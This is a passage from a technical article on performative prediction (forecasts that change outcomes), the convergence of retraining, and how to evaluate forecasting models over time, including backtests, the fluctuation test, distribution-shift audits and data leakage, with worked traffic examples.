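- For randomised calibration, they may know all past outcomes and the probabilities of the draw, but not the number drawn. Foster and Sergiu Hart set out these terms in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), where the opponent may know the forecasting procedure. An app that publishes the number before drivers choose their route breaks this condition.
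- For defensive forecasting, they may see the published number itself. In exchange, the guarantee covers only tests that vary continuously with the forecast.
- For adaptive conformal inference, they may see the published interval, because the proof only adds up hits and misses. But people who always managed to escape a finite interval would force the forecaster to publish infinite ones nine times out of ten, as the road works did.

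All of these methods also need each outcome before they can correct for it. Gibbs and Candès assume that the outcome arrives before the next forecast and leave delayed outcomes as an open problem.

The guarantees also take people's reactions as given, even where a different forecast would have led to a better outcome. Perdomo's theorem on calibrated forecasts that change outcomes has the same limitation. If drivers behave like Dawid's opponent, defensive forecasts settle near 0.5 and half of all trips are slow. The operator could make every trip fast by publishing 0.9 each morning, although that forecast would be about as badly calibrated as possible.

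## The case for treating a forecast as an action

An operator whose forecast determines how many trips are slow is making a decision about traffic as well as a prediction. Researchers who hold the fifth view judge a forecast by its consequences, as they would any other decision. The problem they study is almost a century old and began as an argument that economic forecasting was hopeless.

### Whether a public forecast can come true

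In 1928, many economists hoped that new statistical methods would let them predict the course of the economy. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that year that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people do, and so invalidate itself. He concluded that the problem affects predictions about society in general, and that economic theory and statistics alone could not solve it.

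Two papers from 1954 gave a more hopeful answer, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani about prices and the other by Herbert Simon about elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. They argued that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a public forecast can allow for the reaction in advance.

Simon studied bandwagon effects, in which voters join the expected winner, and underdog effects, in which they turn against that candidate. Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and gains 0.2 points for each point the forecast is above 50%. If a pollster publishes 52%, she gets 52.4%. If the pollster publishes 52.5%, she gets 52.5%, so the forecast changes the result and is still correct. With an underdog effect of the same size, the correct forecast is about 51.7%.

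The pollster wants a fixed point of the response function R. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that one always exists if R is continuous and outcomes stay within fixed limits, such as 0 and 1. The proof can be seen by plotting R in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the outcome equals the forecast. The curve of R starts on or above the diagonal, because no outcome is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no outcome is above 1. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that is a fixed point. Defensive forecasting relies on the same fact about continuous functions.

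If R jumps, its graph can pass from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it. This happens in Boeken and colleagues' example of a COVID-19 surge, where the government intervenes as soon as the forecast exceeds 0.5. Such jumps are common, because many institutions act only when a forecast passes a threshold.

When R is continuous, the proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but as Perdomo points out, it gives no efficient way to find one. It also does not show whether a correct forecast leads to a good outcome.

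### Stable models and optimal models

In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt brought the problem into machine learning. The economists had considered a single published number, such as next year's price. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and people can change the model's inputs as well as the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict success at school.

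The 2020 framework describes all such reactions with a distribution map D. For each model θ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, D(θ) is the distribution of the data that arise once that model is in use. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

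A model can now be the best in two ways. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), the data that θ produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it produces itself.

An operator can check stability by collecting data while the model is in use, fitting a new model to them and seeing whether it does better. The operator can't check optimality this way, because the data generally don't show what would have happened under another model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data collected under a stable model never contradict it.

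### When retraining settles down

The usual answer to distribution shift is to retrain the model on recent data. If the shift comes from the model itself, each retrained model changes the data again. Suppose that publishing a travel time of y minutes for the main road leads to an average trip of

R(y) = 60 − 0.5y,

because a longer forecast sends more drivers to the side road. The operator leaves each forecast up for a few weeks, then replaces it with the average trip over those weeks. A first forecast of 60 leads to trips of 30 minutes, so the operator publishes 30. Trips then take 45 minutes, and so on. The forecasts swing back and forth but settle at 40, where the forecast and the outcome agree.

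If drivers react more strongly, so that R(y) = 60 − 1.2y, the stable forecast is about 27.3 minutes, but retraining moves the forecast away from that value even when it starts close by. The last column of the table shows what happens if the operator instead moves the forecast only halfway from its old value to the latest average.

| Round | R(y) = 60 − 0.5y, full retraining | R(y) = 60 − 1.2y, full retraining | R(y) = 60 − 1.2y, moving halfway |
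|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| 2 | 45 | 31.2 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 22.56 | 27.27 |
| 4 | 41.25 | 32.93 | 27.27 |

In the third column, the distance from the stable forecast grows by a fifth each time. The swings stop growing only when they reach a limit, such as the time the trip takes on an empty road, and they continue even then.

This weakens the case for quick updating. A forecaster who repeats the latest value recovers fastest from a new speed limit, but here doing so causes the swings. If each forecast instead moves a fraction a of the way from the previous forecast to the latest value, each update multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by 1 − 2.2a, so the swings die out only if a is below about 0.91.

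The central theorem of the 2020 paper gives a condition under which full retraining works. It uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data react. Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε units. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one has to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. At a distance d from the minimum, the slope is at least γd.
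- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For the road, we use half the squared error, ½(y − t)², as the loss when the trip takes t minutes. Its slope in y is y − t, so γ and β are both 1 and the condition is that ε is below 1. The condition holds for the first response, where ε = 0.5 and the distance halves each round, but fails for the second, where ε = 1.2.

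The proof compares two models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) be the best model on the data that θ produces.

1. On φ's data, the slope of the average loss is zero at G(φ), because that is where the minimum lies.
2. The data of θ and φ differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, where the bars stand for distance. At the same point G(φ), the slope on θ's data is therefore at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
3. By strong convexity, the slope at that point is also at least γ‖G(φ) − G(θ)‖.

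Together, these steps give

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged. Setting φ equal to this stable model gives the rate at which retraining converges to it.

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the 2020 paper also showed that retraining may fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is not met. The limit on the response is a worst-case condition, so a particular response that exceeds it may still be manageable, as the halfway column shows. With the loss used here, moving halfway is the same as taking one gradient step of size 0.5, a variant that Kehrenberg and colleagues call repeated gradient descent.

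Updating the forecast in smaller steps does not help when it is strongly self-fulfilling. Suppose drivers rush to fill up when they expect queues at petrol stations, and a forecast queue of y minutes produces a real one of 1.2y − 5 minutes. A forecast of 25 minutes is correct. A forecast of 26 minutes produces a queue of 26.2 minutes, so any step towards the latest outcome moves the forecast further from 25.

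### Learning and steering

A forecaster can lower the performative risk in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by comparing a new model θ with the model φ that is now in use:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the bracket is the new model's loss on current data, and lowering it is ordinary learning. The bracketed term is how much that loss changes once people react to the new model. Lowering the bracketed term is steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

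Suppose trips on the earlier road, where R(y) = 60 − 0.5y, become more regular when fewer drivers use it. At a forecast of 40, the variance of trip times is 40, and each extra minute in the forecast lowers it by 9. The stable forecast of 40 is right on average and has an expected squared error of 40. If the operator publishes 42, trips take 39 minutes on average, so the forecast is three minutes too high, but the variance falls to 22. The expected squared error is then 3² + 22 = 31, the lowest possible for any forecast. On the old data, collected at a forecast of 40, a forecast of 42 would have had an error of 2² + 40 = 44. Moving from 40 to 42 therefore adds 4 to the error through worse learning but removes 13 through steering.

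Retraining would undo this improvement. The operator would see trips of 39 minutes, publish 39, then 40.5, and end up back at 40.

The 2020 paper also shows that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. This limit can be very loose. In the original example, where the variance stays the same, forecasts can be up to 30 minutes off, so L is 30 and the limit is 2 × 30 × 0.5 = 30 minutes, but the stable and optimal forecasts are both 40 minutes. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that for some simple responses the two are far apart, and retraining then cannot find the optimum.

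An extreme case shows how little stability can mean. Suppose a bank fails with exactly the probability that a trusted forecaster publishes, so R(p) = p. Every forecast is then calibrated and stable. The expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and zero for 0 or 1, so the forecaster can get a perfect score by announcing either that the bank is certain to survive or that it is certain to fail.

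Both announcements get the same Brier score, although the outcomes are very different for depositors. Perdomo mentions that a loss can also include a term for the outcome itself. If each failure adds 1 to the loss, announcing failure gives a loss of 1 and announcing survival gives a loss of 0. Somebody then has to decide which outcomes to reward, a value judgment that a forecaster may have no authority to make.

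Researchers disagree about how far forecasters should use this influence. Fybish and Susnjak summarise two positions that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi describes and rejects. On the appraisal view, a forecast's effects can be beneficial, so modellers may consider them when choosing a model. Khosrowi objects that values may then shape models in ways that damage the models' credibility. On the mitigation view, modellers should predict people's reactions to a forecast and correct for those reactions, which may mean giving up good effects. For example, a forecast that a patient will be readmitted to hospital is useful if it helps prevent the readmission, even though the forecast then turns out to be wrong.

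Steering also requires influence. Hardt and others have proposed a measure called performative power, which is how much a firm can change people's behaviour through its predictions. An app that few drivers use has almost none, so its operator can treat forecasting as ordinary learning.

### Calibrated forecasts that carry no information

The retraining theorem assumes a limited sensitivity, which excludes jumps. Perdomo's theorem of 2025 needs no such condition. Its method turns an online calibration algorithm, such as defensive forecasting, into a fixed forecasting rule:

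1. Run the algorithm on n cases in turn, publishing each forecast and recording the outcome that follows.
2. Keep all n forecasting rules that the algorithm used along the way.
3. For each new case, pick one of these rules at random and publish its forecast.

The algorithm's guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, including the one that people's reactions to the forecasts produce. Choosing among the forecasting rules at random gives new cases the same mixture of rules as the earlier ones, so the calibration carries over, apart from sampling error.

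Perdomo also gives the number of cases this takes. Suppose the forecasts have to pass k tests, each of which looks for a particular pattern in the errors and varies continuously with the forecast. With probability 1 − δ, no test finds an average error larger than

√(k/n) + 4√((ln k + ln(1/δ))/n).

For ten tests and a probability of 95%, this is about 0.12 after 10,000 cases and 0.012 after a million. It shrinks as fast as in ordinary prediction, where forecasts don't affect outcomes.

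The theorem holds even if the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some value. This matters for schools, because counsellors often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. But the theorem assumes that a forecast about a person affects only that person's outcome, not the model's inputs or other people's outcomes. A traffic app that gives drivers separate forecasts violates this assumption, because each driver's trip depends on the forecasts other drivers receive.

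Perdomo then proves that forecasts with this kind of calibration are stable, meaning that if the tests include a set of rival models, none of the rivals does noticeably better on the data the forecasts produce. Stable forecasts can still be far from optimal. In his counterexample, a forecast p makes an event happen with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. As in the surge example, no single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is calibrated on average.

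The calibrated forecaster has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible result in this situation, and explains none of the variation in outcomes. A forecaster who always states 0 is off by one percentage point, because the event then happens 1% of the time, and has an expected squared error of 0.01. In this example, requiring calibration makes the expected squared error about 25 times as large.

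Perdomo's example proves that this can happen, but not how often it does. If a forecast hardly affects the event, steering gains little, and calibration remains a sensible requirement. The theorem is a warning about forecasts with a large audience, such as election polls or the outlook for a bank.

### Estimating the response

A forecaster who knew R would not need to retrain at all. Full retraining failed on the response 60 − 1.2y, where publishing 30 led to trips of 24 minutes and publishing 24 led to trips of 31.2. If the operator assumes that R is a straight line, these two observations give a slope of −1.2 and a constant of 60, from which the operator can calculate the stable forecast of 27.3.

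Kehrenberg and colleagues describe Licong Lin and Zrnic's general version of this approach. The forecaster deploys a range of models, uses the resulting data to fit a model of the response, then chooses the forecasting model with the lowest predicted performative risk. The choice can be wrong because the estimate is noisy when there are few observations, or because the response does not take the assumed form, which more data will not correct. Songkai Xue and Yuekai Sun guard against the second error by choosing the model that does best under the worst response within some distance of the estimate.

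Data from a single deployed model are often useless for working out whether its forecasts affect what people do. Suppose an app always forecasts a 45-minute drive on wet mornings and a 30-minute drive on dry ones. Nobody can tell from its records whether drivers reacted to the forecast or to the rain. The operator has to vary the forecast deliberately, as in Gower-Winter and colleagues' detection method.

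A method by Meena Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner reduces the number of such trials. After deploying one model, the operator can compute the loss of every other model on the same data. People's reactions can change that loss by at most Lε times the distance between the two models. If another model's loss is still too high after subtracting this amount, the operator can rule that model out without deploying it. The method requires a reliable upper limit on ε, which somebody has to estimate or assume.

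The weakest point of this literature is its evidence. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records what happened when an institution deployed many different models. Most experiments take a real dataset, such as loan applications, and add an invented rule for how people respond to the model. In the most common version, each applicant changes their inputs to maximize their score minus a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The experiments show that the methods work if people respond as assumed, but whether they do is still an open question in each application.

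### Memory, rivals and outside change

The basic framework assumes that deploying a given model always leads to the same data, regardless of what came before, and that people have finished reacting before the operator retrains. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to a new app within hours, while loan applicants may take years to work out what a bank's model rewards.

Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj added memory in 2022 by letting today's data depend on yesterday's data as well as on the model. Suppose that only half of the effect of a new forecast arrives by the time the operator retrains:

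new time = 0.5 × old time + 0.5 × (60 − 1.2y).

If the operator always publishes the latest travel time, each new forecast is 30 − 0.1y. This gives the same numbers as the halfway column of the table, so full retraining now settles near 27.3. Slow reactions can therefore stabilise retraining, but they also make a single trial misleading, because the operator sees only half of the eventual effect.

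A second forecaster can have the opposite effect. Suppose two apps publish forecasts y and z, and the trip takes 60 − 0.6y − 0.6z minutes. If one app keeps its forecast fixed, the other can retrain safely because its own sensitivity is 0.6. If both start at 30 and retrain at the same time, each new forecast is 60 − 1.2y, and the growing swings return. Neither operator can discover this by studying only the effect of its own forecast. Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu analysed such settings and, according to Kehrenberg and colleagues, found that retraining by several institutions can converge or become chaotic.

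The framework deliberately leaves out outside change, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge, but retraining can still cope with some of it. If road works add 15 minutes, so that R(y) = 75 − 0.5y, the stable forecast moves from 40 to 50, and retraining gives successive forecasts of 55, 47.5 and 51.25 as it approaches 50. An operator who had estimated R once and then stopped collecting data would keep publishing 40, even though trips would take 55 minutes.

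Other extensions make the theory fit modern models better. The original theory requires the loss to be strongly convex in the model's parameters, a condition that neural networks usually violate. Mehrnaz Mofakhami, Ioannis Mitliagkas and Gauthier Gidel instead required convexity in the model's predictions, which is much easier to satisfy, and assumed that people react to those predictions rather than to the parameters. That assumption is also more realistic, since few loan applicants see the parameters of a bank's model. For losses that are not convex at all, Qiang Li and Hoi-To Wai proved only that training reaches a point where small changes to the model bring almost no improvement on the data that results from deploying it.

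### Learning from people who have already reacted

The theorem on retraining also assumes that the operator sees the whole distribution D(θ). In practice the operator has a few weeks of data, and any sampling error affects the next forecast, which changes the next data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives how these errors accumulate when each round brings a fresh sample of n observations. It keeps the conditions of the 2020 theorem and adds others.

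On the road, the calculation is short. Let trip times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes and let each forecast be the average of 20 mornings. An ordinary average has a standard error of 5/√20 = 1.12 minutes. With retraining, each round passes on its error multiplied by the slope r of the response, so after many rounds the variance is larger by the factor

1 + r² + r⁴ + … = 1/(1 − r²).

With r = −0.5, the factor is 1.33, and the published forecast lies within about 2.5 minutes of the stable one 95% of the time. With r = −0.9, the factor is 5.3 and the range doubles to about 5 minutes. Retraining would still converge if data were unlimited, but with limited data the operator would see the forecasts keep fluctuating.

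The operator has to know r to compute such a range. Li and colleagues propose estimating it by deploying slightly altered versions of the model, for example by charging slightly different prices in different local markets. This again means experimenting on the people the forecasts are about.

The problem is harder when the operator keeps retraining the model on the same people and then releases it to everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routing app that a company tests in San Francisco before launching it across the Bay Area. Its test users have already changed their routes in response to earlier versions, so their data no longer represent drivers who have never seen the app.

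Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the additional error. These limits depend on m/n, the largest share of the sample whose data change in any one round. In ordinary learning, the limit falls to zero as the sample grows, but when people react to predictions, it does so only if m/n also falls to zero. Each round of retraining on the same people raises the limit further, in some cases exponentially. In the worst case, test users do what the app predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the model does well in testing but fails for everyone else.

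Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the version trained before anyone reacted has the strongest guarantee. The later data are still useful because they show how many people react. The company can release the first version and use the reactions of its test users to estimate how far the launch will shift the data.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the size of these limits with German employment records. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3%, had at least one changed characteristic two weeks later. For a model retrained on such data, the limit on the gap between its logarithmic loss on the sample and on the population is 0.3. Sampling accounts for only 0.01 of this and the changed data for 0.29. A forecaster who always states 50% has a logarithmic loss of 0.69, so a limit of 0.3 is too loose to help much in practice. They present the calculation as an illustration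 because employment agencies rarely keep the records of past predictions that a real application would need.

They also describe a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In a simulation in which an agency gives job training to the people with the highest predicted risk, the upper limit on error rises with the number of people trained. But the actual error does not necessarily rise with it. In the bank example, the forecast completely controls the outcome, so a forecaster who announces 0 or 1 makes no errors. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) derives a similar limit for yes-or-no predictions, and in its traffic example the model's complexity matters less than it would if nobody reacted. The general limits therefore do not show whether reactions make learning harder, which depends on how people respond.

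## How to measure robustness over time

Theory rarely shows which model will cope best on a particular road, so an operator has to compare the models' past errors. But forecasters disagree about whether to compare average accuracy, accuracy in the worst period, speed of recovery after a change, or coverage while conditions are changing. The table gives invented errors, in minutes, for four travel-time models. Road works start in March and continue through June. The last column shows how often each model's 90% intervals contained the outcome from March to May.

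| Model | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 55% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 70% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 65% |
| D | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 90% |

A different model does best on each of the four measures. Model A has the lowest average error, 2.7 minutes. B has the lowest error in its worst month, C's error returns to normal after one month, and only D's intervals maintain their stated coverage.

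All four measures can mislead. The average depends on how often conditions change during the test. The road works add 10 minutes to A's total error and 7 to C's, while in ordinary months A is one minute better, so A has the lower average only if such changes are more than three months apart. The worst month is a single observation and may reflect bad luck. Speed of recovery favours models that were already poor, since the error of a model that is always 20 minutes off doesn't rise when conditions change. Coverage means little without the width of the intervals, because infinitely wide intervals always contain the outcome.

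### Backtests that move through time

A backtest can measure robustness over time if it covers several changes in conditions. In a rolling-origin backtest, the analyst picks a date (the origin), gives the model only the data available by then, and scores its forecasts for the following days or weeks. The analyst then moves the origin forward and repeats the process, either retraining the model each time or keeping it fixed.

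A backtest has to use only data that was available at the time of each forecast. Checking that the data is dated before the forecast is not enough, because organisations revise their figures. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original numbers, so a backtest for 2000 would use figures that nobody had at the time. The backtest also has to withhold outcomes from the model for as long as they would take to arrive in practice. In Fentazi and colleagues' experiments, this delay was enough to erase most of the gains from test-time adaptation.

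Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* that most tests of pretrained models use many series but only one forecast origin for each. Such tests show how well a model copes with different kinds of data, but a single test window may contain no change in conditions. The choice of series also affects the results. In a study they cite, 46% of the models could each be made to look like the best one by selecting just four test datasets. Meyer and colleagues recommend varying both the series and the origin.

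Errors also need a baseline, because some periods are harder to forecast than others. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), a common measure, divides a model's average error by the seasonal naive method's average error on the training data. Suppose the naive method was off by 4 minutes on last year's training data, and road works now raise its error to 8. A model that is off by 6 minutes during the works has a MASE of 1.5, which makes it look worse than the naive method even though it is more accurate over the same weeks.

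In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested thirteen methods on daily exchange rates from January 2026. The seasonal naive baseline had a MASE of 2.41, and the best method had 2.39. An operator should therefore compare each model with the baseline over the same test period.

A single series can also distort the average of such ratios. In the same study, one Danish hydropower series was almost always zero, so its naive error was close to zero too. Dividing by that error pushed the average MASE of two neural networks across 47 electricity series to around a million. Moghadasi and Ghaderi dropped the series and based their main comparison on ranks, which had led to the same conclusion with or without it. But ranks alone are a poor measure of robustness because they ignore the size of errors. A model that narrowly beats the others on most series and does very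 badly on a few still gets a good average rank.

The remaining step is to split the results by regime, meaning a recognisable set of conditions such as weekends or road works. Bishi and colleagues cite a study of traffic speeds in which the error was 3 miles per hour overall but nearly 11 during transitions. The analyst should define the regimes before looking at the errors, using something known in advance, such as the calendar. Selecting periods by their outcomes distorts the scores, most seriously for extreme events.

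### When one model beats another

Sometimes nobody knows in advance where one regime ends and the next begins. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, developed the fluctuation test for this case. It follows the relative accuracy of two models through time instead of testing only which is better on average:

1. For each week, subtract model B's loss from model A's, where the loss might be the squared error.
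2. Average these differences over a rolling window of m weeks.
3. Multiply the average by √m and divide by s, the standard deviation of the weekly differences, adjusted for any correlation between weeks.
4. Plot the result for every window and check whether it ever crosses a critical value.

Suppose A's loss is lower than B's by 1 on average for 100 weeks, then higher by 1 for the next 100. The average difference over the whole period is zero, so an ordinary test detects no difference between the models. With a window of 100 weeks and s = 2, the statistic starts at √100 × (−1)/2 = −5, passes through 0 and ends at +5. Such large values are very unlikely if the models are equally accurate throughout. A single comparison would use a critical value of about 1.96 at the 5% level, but the fluctuation test needs a higher one because it covers many windows, and the statistic could exceed the critical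 value by chance in any of them.

The user has to choose the window, and Krueger's software for the test accepts windows from 10% to 90% of the evaluation period. A short window dates a change more precisely but is noisier, while a long one can average out a brief failure. A significant result doesn't prove that anything changed, since a model that is better by the same amount every week will also produce one. The plotted path helps to distinguish a change from a constant advantage. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, instead propose testing directly for shifts in the average loss difference.

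Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, warns that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. Looking for breaks in the data or in a model's coefficients is therefore no substitute for measuring its performance directly. For example, a lower speed limit permanently changes the average trip time, but a forecaster who repeats yesterday's time is wrong only once. If trips become more erratic around the same average, forecasts get worse even though no coefficient has changed.

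### Nine shifts in road traffic

Many operators still measure how far new data have moved from the old, because they can do this before enough outcomes arrive to judge the forecasts. Bishi and colleagues tested whether such distances identify the shifts that harm the forecasts. They used two frozen models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, and three standard traffic datasets. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY contain speeds from 207 and 325 sensors, and LargeST-SD contains vehicle counts from 716.

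In each dataset, they compared weekends with weekdays, off-peak with peak hours, and one geographical group of sensors with the rest. They measured the severity of each shift mainly by the Wasserstein distance between the raw readings, which is how far the readings in one set would have to move on average to match those in the other. The table shows the distance for each shift and the resulting change in mean absolute error. The distances are comparable only within a dataset.

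| Dataset and shift | Distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LargeST-SD, weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| LargeST-SD, other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
| LargeST-SD, off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| METR-LA, weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA, other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| METR-LA, off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| PEMS-BAY, other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
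| PEMS-BAY, weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY, off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |

In every dataset, the off-peak shift had the largest distance and also the largest fall in error. The weekend shift on LargeST-SD had the smallest distance in its dataset but raised Chronos-2's error the most of all nine shifts. The change of sensors on METR-LA raised TimesFM's error the most but had only the second-largest distance of the three shifts in its dataset. An operator who investigated only the shift with the largest distance in each dataset would have missed both of these.

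This is partly because quiet roads produce small errors. Relative to the amount of traffic, Chronos-2's off-peak error on LargeST-SD rose by 63%, so even the direction of the effect depends on the measure. Across the nine settings, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47. When Bishi and colleagues instead measured how much of the models' advantage over a historical average disappeared, the correlation was 0.02. Nine settings are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction. Another study they cite compared whole datasets with one another and found a correlation above 0.60.

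Bishi and colleagues suggest this is because the distance mostly reflects changes in level and scale, which instance normalisation removes. That can't be the full explanation, because measuring the distance on normalised data did not help. The distance also ignores the order of the readings, so it can miss a change in how they vary over the day.

The weekend failure would also have led an operator to choose the wrong model. Chronos-2 ranked second of six models on LargeST-SD on weekdays but fifth at weekends, behind a plain historical average. Bishi and colleagues resampled the days in the test period to see how far the increase in error depended on particular days. The 95% interval for the increase ran from 13% to 45% for Chronos-2 but from −2% to 20% for TimesFM, so only Chronos-2's increase is well established.

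The registered prediction was that an adapter would undo at least 10% of the drop in accuracy on weekends. The adapter takes one training step on each stretch of history the model receives, without using later outcomes. It cut the pinball loss by 13.1% on weekday validation data, but on weekends it raised the loss by 8.3% and increased the average error at every horizon. Testing on weekdays alone would have made the adapter look like an improvement.

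Including weekends in the training data nearly halved the weekend error of Graph WaveNet, a network that Bishi and colleagues trained on data from the same roads. Its error was 29.3 vehicles per 15 minutes after training on weekdays only, and 15.4 after training on an equally large set that included weekends. The best remedy for the frozen models was to switch by date, using Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends. This gave a weekend error of 21.6, compared with 26.1 for Chronos-2 and 23.8 for TimesFM.

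The audit covers two models in one field and contains only one harmful change over time. Its result for switching sensors in LargeST-SD is also fragile, because the effect changes sign when the sensors are grouped differently. The audit is good evidence that a small distance does not guarantee that a change is harmless, but weak evidence about how often distances are misleading.

### How later information gets into a test

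Leakage means that information from after the forecast date reaches the model in a backtest. For example, the public training data of the Moirai models includes PEMS-BAY and LargeST. The training data of Chronos-2 and TimesFM may include them too, though this would probably affect weekday and weekend errors alike.

Such overlaps are common. Meyer and colleagues checked 401 datasets against the papers on 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them. Overlaps are hard to spot from dataset names. One widely used electricity dataset appears under three names, and another is a copy of an Australian dataset with every value divided by 1,000.

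Leakage of test data into training can make a model's measured error much lower. Meyer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment from GIFT-Eval, which compared a Moirai model that had seen some of the test data with one that had not. The percentage error of the version that had seen test data was 4 points lower for the small model and 34 points lower for the large one. The two versions also differed in the rest of their training data, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

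A model can benefit from training data that overlaps the test period even if it has never seen the test series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro after training on data for the city's buses, trains and roads. The error was 248 when the training data continued into the test period and 439 when it stopped before. Meyer and colleagues found a smaller effect for the 2020 stock market crash. Training on seven other stock indices through the crash cut the error for the S&P 500 in the first months from about 217 to 190, although these were only seven of the 484 training series.

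Auditors cannot yet detect leakage reliably. A low error is weak evidence of it, since a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast anyway. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model briefly on the suspect dataset. If the error falls quickly while the parameters barely move, the model may have seen the data before. Across six models, the best version of this test reached a correlation of 0.125 with the documented training data, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It also cleared 97% of cases in the TIME benchmark, which was published after the models, but a detector that flagged nothing would have cleared all of them.

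Meyer and colleagues therefore want test data from after the last training date of every model in the comparison. Moghadasi and Ghaderi followed this approach with seven groups of series from 2026, and pretrained models still did best in five. Their largest advantage was on weekly views of Wikipedia pages, where their error was 28% lower than that of the best classical method. Wikipedia page views make up most of TimesFM's training data. Compared with the Chronos models, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better on Wikipedia but only 0.09 places better on the other series.

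Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that a later test period prevents memorisation but not familiarity with a domain. Because there is only one such domain, some other feature of page views that suits TimesFM could also explain the gap. Familiarity helps in forecasting page views, but an advantage that depends on it is weak evidence of how well the model would forecast a new kind of series.

Language models that forecast events have further sources of leakage because they can search the web. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January–September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Even when pages are dated correctly, their ranking can reveal information about later events, since today's search engines rank old pages by what later became important.

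*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on the same 300 questions under different search conditions. GLM-5 scored 45 out of 100 without search, 72 with search restricted by date, and 56 when a second model also removed results that seemed to contain later information. This extra filter lowered all four models' scores by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main benchmark. The filter removed more than half of all results, including some legitimate ones, so the drop doesn't measure leakage alone.

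Test questions can reveal their answers if somebody chose them after the outcomes were known. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

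A model's stated training cutoff is also an unreliable boundary, because developers may add later data during the final stages of training. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after it or using the release date instead.

### How quickly an evaluation goes out of date

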